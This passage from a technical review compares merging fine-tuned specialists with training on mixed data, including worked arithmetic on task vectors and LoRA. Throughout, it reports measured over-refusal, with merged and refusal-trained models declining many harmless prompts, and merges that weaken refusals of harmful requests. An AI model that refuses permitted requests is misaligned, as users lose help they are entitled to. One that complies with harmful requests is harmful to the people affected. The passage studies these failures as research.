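3. Replace U and V with the nearest matrices whose columns are perpendicular. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) gives the calculation: decompose U itself as PSQᵀ and keep only PQᵀ, then do the same for V.
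4. Multiply the new U, the original strengths and the new V back together, and add the result to the base.

If a refusal direction and a format direction are 60° apart, step 3 turns each by 15° to make a right angle. The merged model then detects slightly different features from those the specialists learned. The closer the original directions are, the more each one turns, up to 45°.

Keeping the strongest pieces isn't always best either. *AdaRank* (2025) found that these pieces helped their own task most but also interfered most with the others. The method also works only on matrices, so it typically uses task arithmetic for biases and normalisation weights, as *ISO* (2026) explains.

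### Why the size of a change matters

A linear merge multiplies each task vector by its coefficient, regardless of the vector's size. When two specialists change a weight in opposite directions, the sign election step in TIES picks the direction of the larger change. A specialist with small changes is at a disadvantage under both methods, but TIES can remove its contribution to a weight completely.

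Choudhary and colleagues faced a problem much like the shop's when they merged a specialist that refused harmful requests with one that graded how harmful medical prompts were. The refusal specialist had about 262,000 training examples and the grading specialist about 9,000. In each layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of sign conflicts. All four merging methods they tried kept most of the refusal behaviour but lost most of the grading ability.

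Averaging two task vectors of different lengths favours the longer one. If they are perpendicular and one is 4.5 times as long as the other, their average has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer vector and 0.22 with the shorter one.

A task vector's length measures how far training moved the weights, which may have little to do with how much the behaviour matters. More data, more training steps or a higher learning rate can make the vector longer. The problem may be worse with adapters, because *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports larger differences in size between LoRA specialists than between fully fine-tuned ones.

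An obvious remedy is to divide each task vector by its length before merging. In the example, the lengths are 1.08 for refusal and 0.48 for format, so the format specialist would get more than twice the refusal specialist's coefficient. Choudhary and colleagues leave this experiment to future work. Equal lengths wouldn't guarantee equal retention, and shrinking the refusal vector could weaken refusals.

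Sign election also makes each specialist's contribution depend on the others. Retraining the refusal specialist can change which of the format specialist's weight changes a TIES merge keeps, but it doesn't affect what the format specialist contributes to a linear merge with fixed coefficients.

Besides conflicts between specialists, interactions between parts of their weight changes can also affect a merge. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, split each specialist's change into two perpendicular parts. When they strengthened one part and held the other fixed, TIES merged the fixed part differently. Merging the two kinds of part separately avoids this.

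Specialists can also disagree about a weight without a sign conflict. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this with a ratio:

coherence = (mean change)² / mean of the squared changes

Identical changes score 1, and changes that cancel completely score 0. In the example, the second weight scores 0.0225 / 0.225 = 0.1. The third scores 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 because its changes are both positive but differ in size. The score measures disagreement between the specialists' weights, which is only a proxy for lost behaviour.

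### Why perpendicular task vectors can still interfere

Task vectors from different specialists are often nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to 0. Ilharco and colleagues speculated that this is why adding them works, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that they never tested whether the method depends on the vectors being nearly perpendicular.

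Sign conflicts can be common even when the cosine is near 0. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, measured cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 between two specialists. The signs of the two specialists' changes agreed about as often as chance would predict, so roughly half the weights that both had changed were in conflict. The cosines were near 0 because the agreements and disagreements balanced out in the total.

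More importantly, the cosine compares weights, and the network's output isn't linear in its weights. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both starting at 1. One specialist raises the first weight to 3, and another raises the second to 3. Their task vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are perpendicular. With an input of 1, the base outputs 1 and each specialist outputs 3. The merged model outputs 3 × 3 = 9, whereas adding the two specialists' effects to the base output would give 5.

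The same thing happens in a real network. For a given prompt, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives. Then approximately

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ₀) + g·τ₁ + g·τ₂ + ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

The last term is the interaction between the specialists. Perpendicular task vectors have τ₁ᵀτ₂ = 0, but that does not limit τ₁ᵀHτ₂. In the toy model, τ₁ᵀHτ₂ equals 4, the difference between 5 and 9.

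Interference doesn't require an interaction. For example, if τ₂ is the format specialist's task vector and the prompt is a harmful request, g·τ₂ is its direct effect on the answer, which can weaken a refusal however small the cosine is.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, propose a better condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task vector should change the output only on its own task's inputs:

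f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + τ₁) for every input x from task 1

and likewise for task 2. In their image models, this held best close to the base and broke down as the coefficients rose above 1. The definition also assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. The shop can't meet that assumption, because a customer asking for a neighbour's address in JSON needs both the refusal and the format behaviour.

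Specialists also interact in language models. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of LoRA specialists and tested whether their effects on the next token's scores also added up. They measured the deviation as a percentage of the merged model's total movement away from the base model. On code prompts, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with task vectors of equal length, the code and safety pair deviated about six percentage points more than the code and maths pair. The difference disappeared on maths prompts. A code specialist paired with a random vector of the same length deviated by at most 0.5%, so the interactions came from what the specialists had learned.

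Cosines, sign conflicts and similar summaries of the weights did not predict the deviation for new pairs. The wording around a prompt also mattered, since putting the code prompts in the instruction template from training shrank the gap between the pairs from 6.9 points to 0.3. The tests mainly covered the first token of each answer, and a deviation isn't always harmful, but the results are good evidence that a developer can't judge a merge from the weights alone.

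Perpendicular task vectors may still help. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, accuracy fell when LoRA specialists for image tasks were less perpendicular. But Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, forced adapters to be strictly perpendicular and found that the concepts they represented still didn't separate cleanly. The two results are compatible if making adapters closer to perpendicular removes one source of interference but not others.

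### The trap in averaging LoRA adapters

Since a LoRA adapter's change is the product BA, it is tempting to average the B matrices, average the A matrices and multiply the results. That gives

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The correct average of the two specialists' updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the A and B factors separately halves this and adds two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that neither specialist learned. Each cross term applies one specialist's output directions to features that the other detects.

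Averaging the factors separately can give a badly wrong result even when both specialists have learned the same change. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with B₁ = 1 and A₁ = 2 for one specialist, and B₂ = −1 and A₂ = −2 for the other. Each specialist's change is BA = 2, but the averaged factors are both 0, so the merged change is 0 and the learned behaviour is lost.

This can happen because many pairs of factors have the same product. *Merging LoRAs like Playing LEGO* (2024) describes another case: reordering the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way leaves the adapter's output unchanged, so the third column of one specialist's B may have nothing to do with the third column of another's. For the same reason, running TIES directly on the factors may elect arbitrary signs.

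The fix is to multiply first and merge afterwards. The developer computes each product BA, including the adapter's scaling constant, and applies the chosen method to those full-sized changes. For a plain average, stacking the factors gives the same result and keeps the adapter small:

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) = ½ [B₁ B₂] × [A₁; A₂]

Here [B₁ B₂] places the B matrices side by side, and [A₁; A₂] stacks A₁ on top of A₂, so two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32. Averaging the factors separately is safe only in special cases, such as when all the specialists share the same A. The cross terms are then B₁A and B₂A, which supply exactly the missing half of the averaged update.

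## Does splitting and merging beat training on one mixed dataset?

Even when the arithmetic of a merge is sound, merging should be compared with the simpler option of training one model on all the data. Researchers who have compared the two disagree about which works better. Much of the disagreement comes from which mixed models they compared against, and some from how they averaged their scores.

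### An early win for merging

Aakanksha and colleagues ran their 2024 comparison on Aya 23 8B, whose developers hadn't optimised it for safety. They trained it in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's replies to adversarial prompts were harmful, and whether its replies to 200 ordinary prompts per language were better than the original model's. The table gives the results for DPO, averaged over the six languages. The "15% safety mix" is the mixed model.

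| Model | Cut in harmful replies (%) | Wins against the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety mix | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9 | 78.5 |

The SLERP merge beat training on the mixed dataset both at reducing harm and on ordinary requests. TIES reduced harm much more than the mix but did worse on ordinary requests, while the linear merge did better on ordinary requests but reduced harm less. Merges of SFT specialists were less successful. Only SLERP beat the mix on both measures, and on average the four merges cut harmful replies by about 4.5 points less than the mix did.

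The mix may also have been a weak baseline. In the table, the model trained only on safety data beat the mixed-data model on both measures, so a mix with more safety data might have beaten it too. Aakanksha and colleagues tried only one mixing ratio, but they searched over five blend values for the merges. The win rates are also less certain than 1,200 judgements would suggest, because the judgements cover the same 200 prompts in six languages.

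In English, mixing was safer than merging. The mix cut harmful replies by 68.8%, compared with 59.7% for TIES, the best of the merges, and 56.1% for SLERP. Mixing was also safer with SFT. SLERP's overall safety advantage came from other languages, especially Hindi, where it cut harmful replies by 61.1% and the mix cut them by 42.7%.

Aakanksha and colleagues split their data by language rather than by behaviour. They trained one SFT model per language, each on the 15% safety mix, and merged all six with TIES. The merged model beat one trained on a single multilingual mix by up to 6.6% on harm and 3.8% on general performance. TIES had done badly on safety when it merged SFT specialists in safety and general tasks, but here every specialist had already learned both behaviours. This is an early hint in favour of soft specialists (models trained mostly, but not only, on one category).

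Developers can also merge first and then continue training. The team merged SFT specialists with SLERP and then ran DPO on the result. This model cut harm by 61.2% and won 74.0% of comparisons. It was safer than a SLERP merge of two DPO specialists but won fewer comparisons.

### How over-refusal can decide the winner

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in a paper whose title also begins *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and used DPO to make them more helpful, honest and harmless. They trained five specialists on ten preference datasets. Three each had a single aim, one combined helpfulness with honesty, and one combined helpfulness with harmlessness.

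The team merged the five specialists using 12 existing methods and RESM, a new singular-vector method that weights each specialist in each layer by its unusually large changes. They also trained three models on mixed data. For the first, they set the mixing ratios by hand. For the second, they selected data with a reward model, and for the third, they used Hummer, which measures and filters out conflicts between preference datasets.

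The main score is the relative improvement over the starting model, averaged over the three aims. On Llama, Hummer gained 10.16% and RESM gained 14.97%. The best existing merging method was TSVM, the basic form of singular-vector merging, which gained 13.00%. Plain TIES gained only 0.49%, so the choice of merging method mattered more than the choice between merging and mixing.

Most of the improvement came from one test. The harmlessness score averages Salad-Bench, the share of replies to harmful prompts that are safe, and OR-Bench, which here means the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. Llama started at 91.2 on Salad-Bench and 27.0 on OR-Bench, so it had far more room to improve on OR-Bench. TSVM raised OR-Bench to 67.8. Since OR-Bench is half of the harmlessness score, which started at 59.1, and harmlessness is a third of the total, its contribution is

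½ × (67.8 − 27.0) / 59.1 × ⅓ ≈ 11.5%

That leaves only 1.5 of TSVM's 13 points for everything else. On the other tests, Hummer did about as well or better. It scored 92.1 on Salad-Bench, compared with 89.4 for TSVM, and was about a point ahead on helpfulness. TSVM was ahead on honesty by 0.6 points, or three prompts out of 500.

Reducing over-refusal is still valuable, since the original Llama refused nearly three-quarters of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. But a merge that weakens refusals in general will also score better on OR-Bench. DELLA-TIES, which randomly drops changes with probabilities that depend on their size and then elects signs, raised OR-Bench from 27.0 to 70.0 while Salad-Bench fell from 91.2 to 88.0. Unsafe replies therefore rose from about 9% to 12%, an increase of more than a third. Its average gain of 11.10% nevertheless looks better than Hummer's.

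Mistral started at 74.7 on OR-Bench, and all the gains were much smaller. Hummer gained 1.53%, TSVM 2.45% and RESM 3.36%. The honesty test, HaluEval-Wild, counts replies without hallucinations, so it is the closest of these tests to verification. All 12 existing merges lowered Mistral's honesty score, by between 0.4 and 6.1 points, while the three mixes stayed within a quarter of a point of the original. DELLA-TIES lost the most, yet its average gain was still positive. A one-point loss could be noise on a 500-prompt test, but a six-point loss probably isn't.

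Yang and colleagues also report that honesty and harmlessness training weaken each other. On Mistral, harmlessness training lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, and honesty training lowered the harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4. On Llama, harmlessness training changed the honesty score by only 0.2 points, equivalent to one prompt.

The harmlessness score makes honesty training look worse for safety than it was. The honesty specialist gave more safe replies to harmful prompts, with Mistral's Salad-Bench score rising from 78.1 to 84.0. But Mistral's score on OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, fell from 74.7 to 60.8. Llama changed in the same directions by smaller amounts. This fits Son and colleagues' finding that training a model to admit ignorance can increase over-refusal. It fits less well with Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, in which pushing a model towards truthful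 answers weakened its refusals. For the shop, this means a verification specialist could add over-refusal to a merge even if its training data contains no safety refusals.

### Where mixed training won easily

In November 2026, Khan and colleagues compared merging specialists with training one model on mixed data, using Laya, a multiple-choice model with 421 million parameters. Each specialist trained on the same 2,818 general examples plus extra examples of one skill: coping with misleading option names, sorting requests to a human-resources department, ignoring instructions injected into the text, or handling long inputs. The mixed model trained on the general examples and all the extra ones.

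The table shows average retention over the four skills, measured against a model trained only on the general examples.

| Method | Average retention (%) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four specialists | 52 | +1.7 |
| Four full task vectors added together | 42 | −9.0 |
| TIES, default settings | 64 | +1.5 |
| TIES, best settings on the test items | 76 | +1.1 |
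| Most confident specialist decides | 54 | +2.4 |
| Mixed training, first run | 120 | +0.3 |
| Mixed training, second run | 116 | +0.9 |

The mixed model's retention can exceed 100% because it also learned from the other specialists' extra examples. Its highest figure, 139% in the first run, was for human-resources requests, where the specialist had improved by only a few points. But mixed training matched or beat the specialists on all four skills. In the first run, the 95% interval for its retention was 104% to 162%, entirely above the best TIES merge's interval of 63% to 89%.

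Letting the most confident specialist decide keeps all four models separate, so their weights can't interfere, but it still retained only 54%. Averaging the models' probabilities did worse, at 26% to 28%. Weight interference therefore can't fully explain the gap. Khan and colleagues suggest that when only one model has a skill, the others easily outvote it.

Random variation between training runs made merging harder. After comparing repeated runs, Khan and colleagues estimate that a specialist's training recipe accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of its extra weight change, and that the rest is noise. Averaging four specialists shrinks each one's useful change to a quarter, while summing their changes at full size keeps all of the noise. Replacing one specialist with another run of the same recipe changed average retention by up to 8 points in the averaged merge and 23 points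 in the summed one, so results from a single merge deserve some suspicion.

Laya is only loosely comparable to the shop's assistant. It can't write text, so it can't refuse in the wrong format or invent a policy, and its examples and labels came from other language models. But the conditions should have suited merging, because the specialists shared a base model and most of their training data.

### Using specialists to guide a mixed run

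Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, use specialists in a different way. They train a specialist on each category, but only to find out how low the loss on that category should go. The method has three steps:

1. Train one DPO specialist per category and record its loss on each of its training examples.
2. Start again from the base model and train on all the categories. Each example counts only to the extent that the new model's loss is higher than the specialist's.
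3. During training, shift attention towards the category that is furthest behind its specialist.

If L is the DPO loss, θ the new model and θᵢ the specialist for category i, the excess loss on an example z is

excess(z) = max{ L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0 }

The method trains the model to minimise the largest average excess of any category. One version changes how much each category's loss counts (reweighting), and the other changes how often it samples from each category (resampling).

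Corrado and colleagues compared this with two fixed mixes and a plain average of the specialists, using Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average benchmark scores for three combinations of categories.

| Method | Helpfulness, coding | Helpfulness, harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Mix, all examples pooled | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
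| Mix, categories sampled equally | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Average of specialists | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

In these results, whether merging beats mixed training depends on the mix and on which categories are included. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the average of specialists beats the pooled mix but loses to equal sampling. With all three categories, equal sampling is the worst of the combined models, mainly because its score on MBPP, a coding test, fell from 49.9 to 27.7. Neither fixed mix is reliably better than the other, so testing only one of them could have reversed the conclusion about merging.

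The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment is the closest of these to combining format with refusal, because it includes IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, and Toxigen, which tests for toxic output. The safety specialist lowered IFEval from 35.3 to 29.0, while the helpfulness specialist raised it to 42.5. Averaging the two specialists gave 39.4, which kept 56% of the helpfulness specialist's gain. Training on the mixed data with equal sampling gave 44.2, or 123% of that gain. Both methods kept almost all of the safety specialist's improvement on Toxigen.

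This doesn't settle the question for the shop. With all three categories, the averaged model retained 91% of the best specialist's IFEval gain, while the model trained on the pooled mix retained only 41%. The helpfulness data wasn't format data. None of the benchmarks measures over-refusal, so a safety specialist could score 100 on Toxigen and still decline too many harmless requests.

AutoMixAlign scored highest in every column, though it beat equal sampling by less than a point on helpfulness and harmlessness. In a further experiment with all three categories, Corrado and colleagues kept equal sampling and only replaced the ordinary loss with the excess loss, which raised the average from 45.0 to 52.1. Adjusting the sampling as well raised it to 53.2. This suggests that most of the improvement came from training less on examples once the model had matched its specialist, which reduced overfitting.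 Specialists may therefore be useful even to a developer who never merges them, because they show when to stop training on each category.

### Merging a mixed model with a narrower one

A developer can also merge a model trained on the full mixed dataset with one trained on only part of it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a 3-billion-parameter safety classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about whether content violates a policy. One model was trained on public safety datasets, and another on the same datasets plus generated examples that distinguish between similar kinds of harm. The two were then merged with a general instruction-following model using SLERP, with a weight of 60% for the model trained on everything, 30% for the public-data model and 10% for the general model.

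The merge beat the model trained on everything on both datasets. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged content that is a violation) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags). On a validation set of fine-grained policies, the merge scored 88.7, the model trained on everything scored 84.4, and the public-data model scored 61.1. On Aegis v2, a standard safety dataset, the merge scored 88.0 and the model trained on everything scored 87.1.

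But the merged model had a different balance of errors. On the fine-grained set, its precision was 92.0%, compared with 75.9% for the mixed model, but its recall was 85.7%, compared with 95.0%. It raised far fewer false alarms but missed more violations. Its F1 was higher, though an operator who cares most about catching violations might not consider it an improvement. The classifier flags anything that scores above 0.5, so raising the mixed model's threshold might have achieved part of the same change without a merge.

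Calvi and colleagues also chose these merging weights using the same validation scores, so the size of the improvement is somewhat optimistic. Because one specialist's data contains all of the other's, their result is better evidence for merging after mixed training than for splitting the data instead.

### What makes the comparisons unfair

Researchers often put more effort into one side of the comparison. Yang and colleagues tested 12 existing merges and three mixes, then compared the best of each. Only three of the 12 merges beat the best mix, Hummer, on Llama, and the median merge gained 8.3%. A developer who chose a merging method in advance would probably have done worse than Hummer, although one who picked either of the other two mixes would have done worse too.

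Hummer's published averages don't match its individual test scores. Recalculating from those scores puts Hummer's gain at about 8.8% instead of 10.16%, and six of the 12 merges would then beat it. One of the five specialists, trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, gained 9.68% without any merging, which was more than eight of the 12 merges.

Choosing settings on the test items inflates scores further. In the Laya experiments, TIES retained 64% at its default settings and 76% at the settings that scored best on the test items. A plain merge retained 52% with a weight of 0.25 on each task vector and 75% with a weight of 0.5. Khan and colleagues call the tuned results optimistic because new items would probably give lower scores. If Aakanksha and colleagues chose their blends using the same prompts that produced their final scores, that selection could easily explain SLERP's three-point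 advantage on harm.

Tuning the merge weights doesn't always help much, however. Corrado and colleagues tried giving the helpfulness specialist 75% of the weight. In the coding experiment, this raised the merged model's average from 39.4 to 40.4, slightly above the resampling version of AutoMixAlign. In the harmlessness experiment, the same weights lowered the Toxigen score from nearly 100 to 78.2 and the overall average from 50.5 to 46.0.

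The two sides may also use different amounts of data and computing power. In each pass through the data, the four Laya specialists trained on 13,998 examples in total, about two and a half times the mixed model's 5,544, because each specialist repeated the general examples. The merged model still did worse. AutoMixAlign takes about as much training as two ordinary mixed runs, one for the specialists and one for the final model. With the same amount of training, a developer could instead try two fixed mixes, which in these experiments would often have been enough to avoid the worse one. Hummer filters out conflicting data that the specialists still train on.

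Most of these comparisons also leave out sequential training, where the model is trained on one category after another. Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama with three datasets. The model had gained 13.00% after the second dataset and 12.21% after the third. Merging with TSVM gained 13.47%, only slightly more than sequential training. Much of the gain from both methods came from reduced over-refusal, and sequential training slightly reduced honesty. On Mistral, the final gains were only 0.35% for sequential training and 0.27% for TSVM.

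Merging gets more search effort partly because a new blend needs no training run, which is a real advantage. It is therefore fairer to give both methods the same total budget for training and evaluation than to allow each the same number of attempts. Settings should be chosen on one set of prompts and the winners compared on another.

For the shop, this probably favours mixing, because it could afford to train on its few thousand examples at several different ratios.

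## When does a merge trade one failure for another?

An average score can hide that a merged model has kept one specialist's behaviour and lost another's. In the clearest example, from July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusal specialist with one that graded harm.

### Refusal without harm grading

Both specialists started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a one-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. The grading specialist learned from the CARES dataset to rate medical prompts on a four-level harm scale. Some prompts were direct, and others hid the request in a role play or an indirect question. The refusal specialist trained on WildJailbreak, a dataset for teaching models to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

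Harm grading resembles verification because the model has to assess a request before responding. It is also partly a format task because the answer has to be one of four labels.

Choudhary and colleagues gave the two specialists equal weight in each merge.

| Model | Harm levels correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
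| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merges kept 88% to 95% of the refusal specialist's gain but at most 16% of the grading specialist's. A developer who tested only jailbreaks would find that the merged model refused nearly three times as many as the base model did, and might call the merge a success.

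The merged models also declined 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the base model. The refusal specialist already declined 26%, so merging didn't cause this over-refusal. The linear and SLERP merges reduced it a little.

The grading specialist's refusal rate of only 0.8% may not be alarming, because its training encouraged it to answer with a harm level. If it answered jailbreaks that way, it would neither refuse them nor help the attacker.

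### Does the size of the changes explain the loss?

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in length between the two task vectors, because the refusal specialist's was several times as long as the other in every layer. The vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other overall.

For TIES, size is a direct explanation, because sign election discarded the grading specialist's change wherever a larger refusal change opposed it.

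Linear averaging halves both task vectors, so the merged weights contain half of the grading change, however large the refusal change is.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, argue that size matters even when a merge simply adds task vectors. Because the sum points mostly along the longer vector, they expect the merged model to behave like that specialist and lose the other's knowledge. But the sum still contains the whole of the shorter vector. If g is the gradient of some output, such as the score of the correct harm label, the average changes that output by approximately

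½ g·τ(grading) + ½ g·τ(refusal)

Making the refusal vector longer doesn't affect the first term, so it reduces grading accuracy only if the second term pushes the model away from the correct label, for example by making a refusal more likely. The vector's length can therefore explain the linear merge's failure only indirectly.

The halving itself may have caused most of the damage. *MAGIC* (2025) describes how combining task vectors changes their size and can weaken the features that a specialist learned. Restoring one specialist's original change in a layer of a merged model strengthens that layer's features again. A half-strength grading specialist might also fail abruptly. If the base model's usual opening word still scores higher than a label, the model will start writing prose and may never give a label.

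Choudhary and colleagues could easily test this by adding half the grading vector to the base model and leaving out the refusal vector. If accuracy were still around 13%, the refusal specialist's size would have had little effect on it. They don't report this test, but they did retrain the refusal specialist on about 9,000 examples, roughly as many as the grading specialist had, and repeat the merges.

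| Model, equal data | Harm levels correct (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal specialist | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| SLERP merge | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

Harm-grading accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5% when the refusal changes in the linear merge were shrunk. It should have risen if large refusal changes had been suppressing harm grading. The halving explanation fits this result better, because both linear merges contained the same half-strength grading change.

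DARE-TIES fits the size explanation much better. In the rerun, its grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, close to the base model's 28.7%. It kept 26% of the grading specialist's gain and 1% of the refusal specialist's, so the rerun traded a failure in grading for a failure in refusal. A different random draw in DARE might change this balance.

Choudhary and colleagues interpret the rerun as causal support for the size explanation, with the caveat that the new refusal specialist was weaker as well as smaller. It refused 77% of jailbreaks instead of 88%, so either difference could have affected the merges. They don't give the new vector's length. They report that the share of weight changes larger than 0.002 fell about 40-fold, but this describes only the largest changes, so a gap in size could remain.

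Their analysis of attention heads is weak evidence about what a merge destroyed. For each model, they searched the 104 heads for a small set that could preserve its performance. Linear averaging and SLERP produced almost the same weights, but the search gave different results for them. The linear merge's set included 82% of the heads found only in the refusal specialist's set and 43% of those found only in the grading specialist's set. For SLERP, the figures were 71% and 67%. The search probably finds one of many workable sets, so the linear merge's lower figure for grading is not good evidence that it selectively damaged grading.

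On balance, size is a good explanation for why TIES favoured refusal, but a poor one for why linear averaging lost harm grading.

### Lost judgement or lost labels?

Choosing among four harm levels at random would give 25% accuracy on average. The base model scored 0.3% and the TIES merge 0.6%, probably because most of their answers contained no usable label. A model that always gave a valid label could also score this low, for example by always choosing a level that rarely occurs in the test.

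This is an inference, because Choudhary and colleagues describe the measure only as four-class accuracy. They don't explain how they extracted a label from an answer or how they scored an answer without one. If unusable answers counted as wrong, then

accuracy = share of answers with a usable label × accuracy on those answers

The linear merge's score of 12.7% could mean that it gave usable labels in 16.5% of its answers and was right in 77% of those, the same rate as the specialist. It would then have kept its judgement and lost only the format. The score could also mean that it gave usable labels in 51% of its answers and guessed. The published scores fit both explanations, so they don't establish that the merged model lost its ability to recognise harm.

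Formatting failures and lost judgement need different fixes. A developer can enforce a format when the model generates its answer, but this won't restore lost judgement. Comparing the model's probabilities for the four labels would help to tell the two problems apart, since this always produces a choice, even when the written answer is malformed.

The experiment also covers only one small model, one pair of specialists and equal merging weights. Giving the grading specialist more weight might have preserved more of its behaviour. The results justify testing for this kind of collapse, but they can't show how often merging refusal and verification specialists would cause it.

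### Which trades have merges made?

Other merges have damaged format more visibly. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined instruction-following models that refuse many harmful requests with specialists in maths and code. One merge of three Llama-3-8B models repeated phrases such as "the answer is 42" regardless of the question. Another merge, of a 13-billion-parameter general model and a code specialist, stopped following instructions. Ma and colleagues describe it as refusing every query, though it still solved 14% of the problems on a coding test. Such a model would appear very safe on a test of harmful requests, so they left out its safety scores.

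Reasoning models use a format in which they write out their reasoning, produce a closing marker, and then give the final answer. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added an instruction-tuned model's task vector to a reasoning model to improve its instruction following. With plain task arithmetic, 6.4% of the answers to IFEval prompts lacked the marker, even though the two models' main directions of change were nearly perpendicular. Without the marker, the reasoning can run into the answer and exceed a length limit or make a JSON object invalid.

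The table sets out how each of the shop's three behaviours could improve at the expense of another.

| Behaviour gained | Behaviour lost | What the shop might see | Evidence from merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Verification | The assistant declines a refund question without checking the policy | Observed for harm grading by Choudhary and colleagues, though lost labels may explain it |
| Refusal | Format | It refuses in prose when the software needs JSON | Possible in the same merges, but not measured separately |
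| Format | Refusal | It fills an address field with a neighbour's address | No published example with a format specialist, but code specialists weakened refusal in Ma and colleagues |
| Format | Verification | It invents a delivery date for a required field | Not shown in a merge, though Usman found it in unmerged models |
| Verification | Format | Its reasoning about the policy spills into the JSON | A close relative in Huang and colleagues, where instruction training disrupted the reasoning format |
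| Verification | Refusal | It confirms that a neighbour placed an order because the claim is true | Not shown in a merge, though Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect in a single model |

Format training could weaken refusals, as code training appears to have done. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 21.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests. A code specialist complied with 61.3%, so its training had evidently left it with much weaker refusals. A TIES merge of the two complied with 45.0%.

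Refusal can also fail without another behaviour replacing it. Merging many specialists can dilute it. Some of Yang and colleagues' merged models answered more harmless requests but also gave more unsafe replies.

### When one specialist is unsafe

In 2024, the main worry was that merging would spread one model's bad behaviour to the merged model. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models. One pair was Mistral, which scored 91.5 on safety, and a science and maths specialist that scored 64.8. The other was Llama-3, which scored 97.9, and a biology specialist that scored 48.3.

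When a grid search chose the merging weights, the TIES merges scored 72.7 and 89.3 for safety. Each merge was safer than the less safe of its two models, so the paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, is a little too strong. But the results were worse when the weights were chosen only to improve specialist knowledge, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly tries new weights close to the best ones so far. The first pair's safety score fell to 61.6, below that of either original model, and the merge's accuracy on science questions also fell slightly.

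Hammoud and colleagues then added refusals to the search data. An uncensored model wrote harmful questions, and the models being merged answered them. A safety classifier identified the refusals, and the team kept one for each question. They searched for weights that did well on both the refusals and the specialist questions.

This raised the first pair's safety score to 78.1 and the second pair's to 96.0, with accuracy no lower than in the search that ignored safety. The first pair still scored below Mistral alone, which had a safety score of 91.5. The search data also contained no harmless requests that look dangerous, so the search did little to select against over-refusal.

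In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng warn that careless merging can spread or amplify individual models' vulnerabilities. For the shop, the unsafe model could easily be its own format specialist.

### Matching the sizes of the changes

Choudhary and colleagues left open whether making the task vectors equally long would help. Rescaling alone has given discouraging results in other models.

*Task Alignment* (2026) tested a merging method that shrinks every specialist's change in each layer to the length of the smallest, then combines them. On specialists for image tasks such as estimating depth and reconstructing human bodies, the method scored 0.878 relative to the specialists, compared with 0.877 for plain averaging and 0.886 for task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient.

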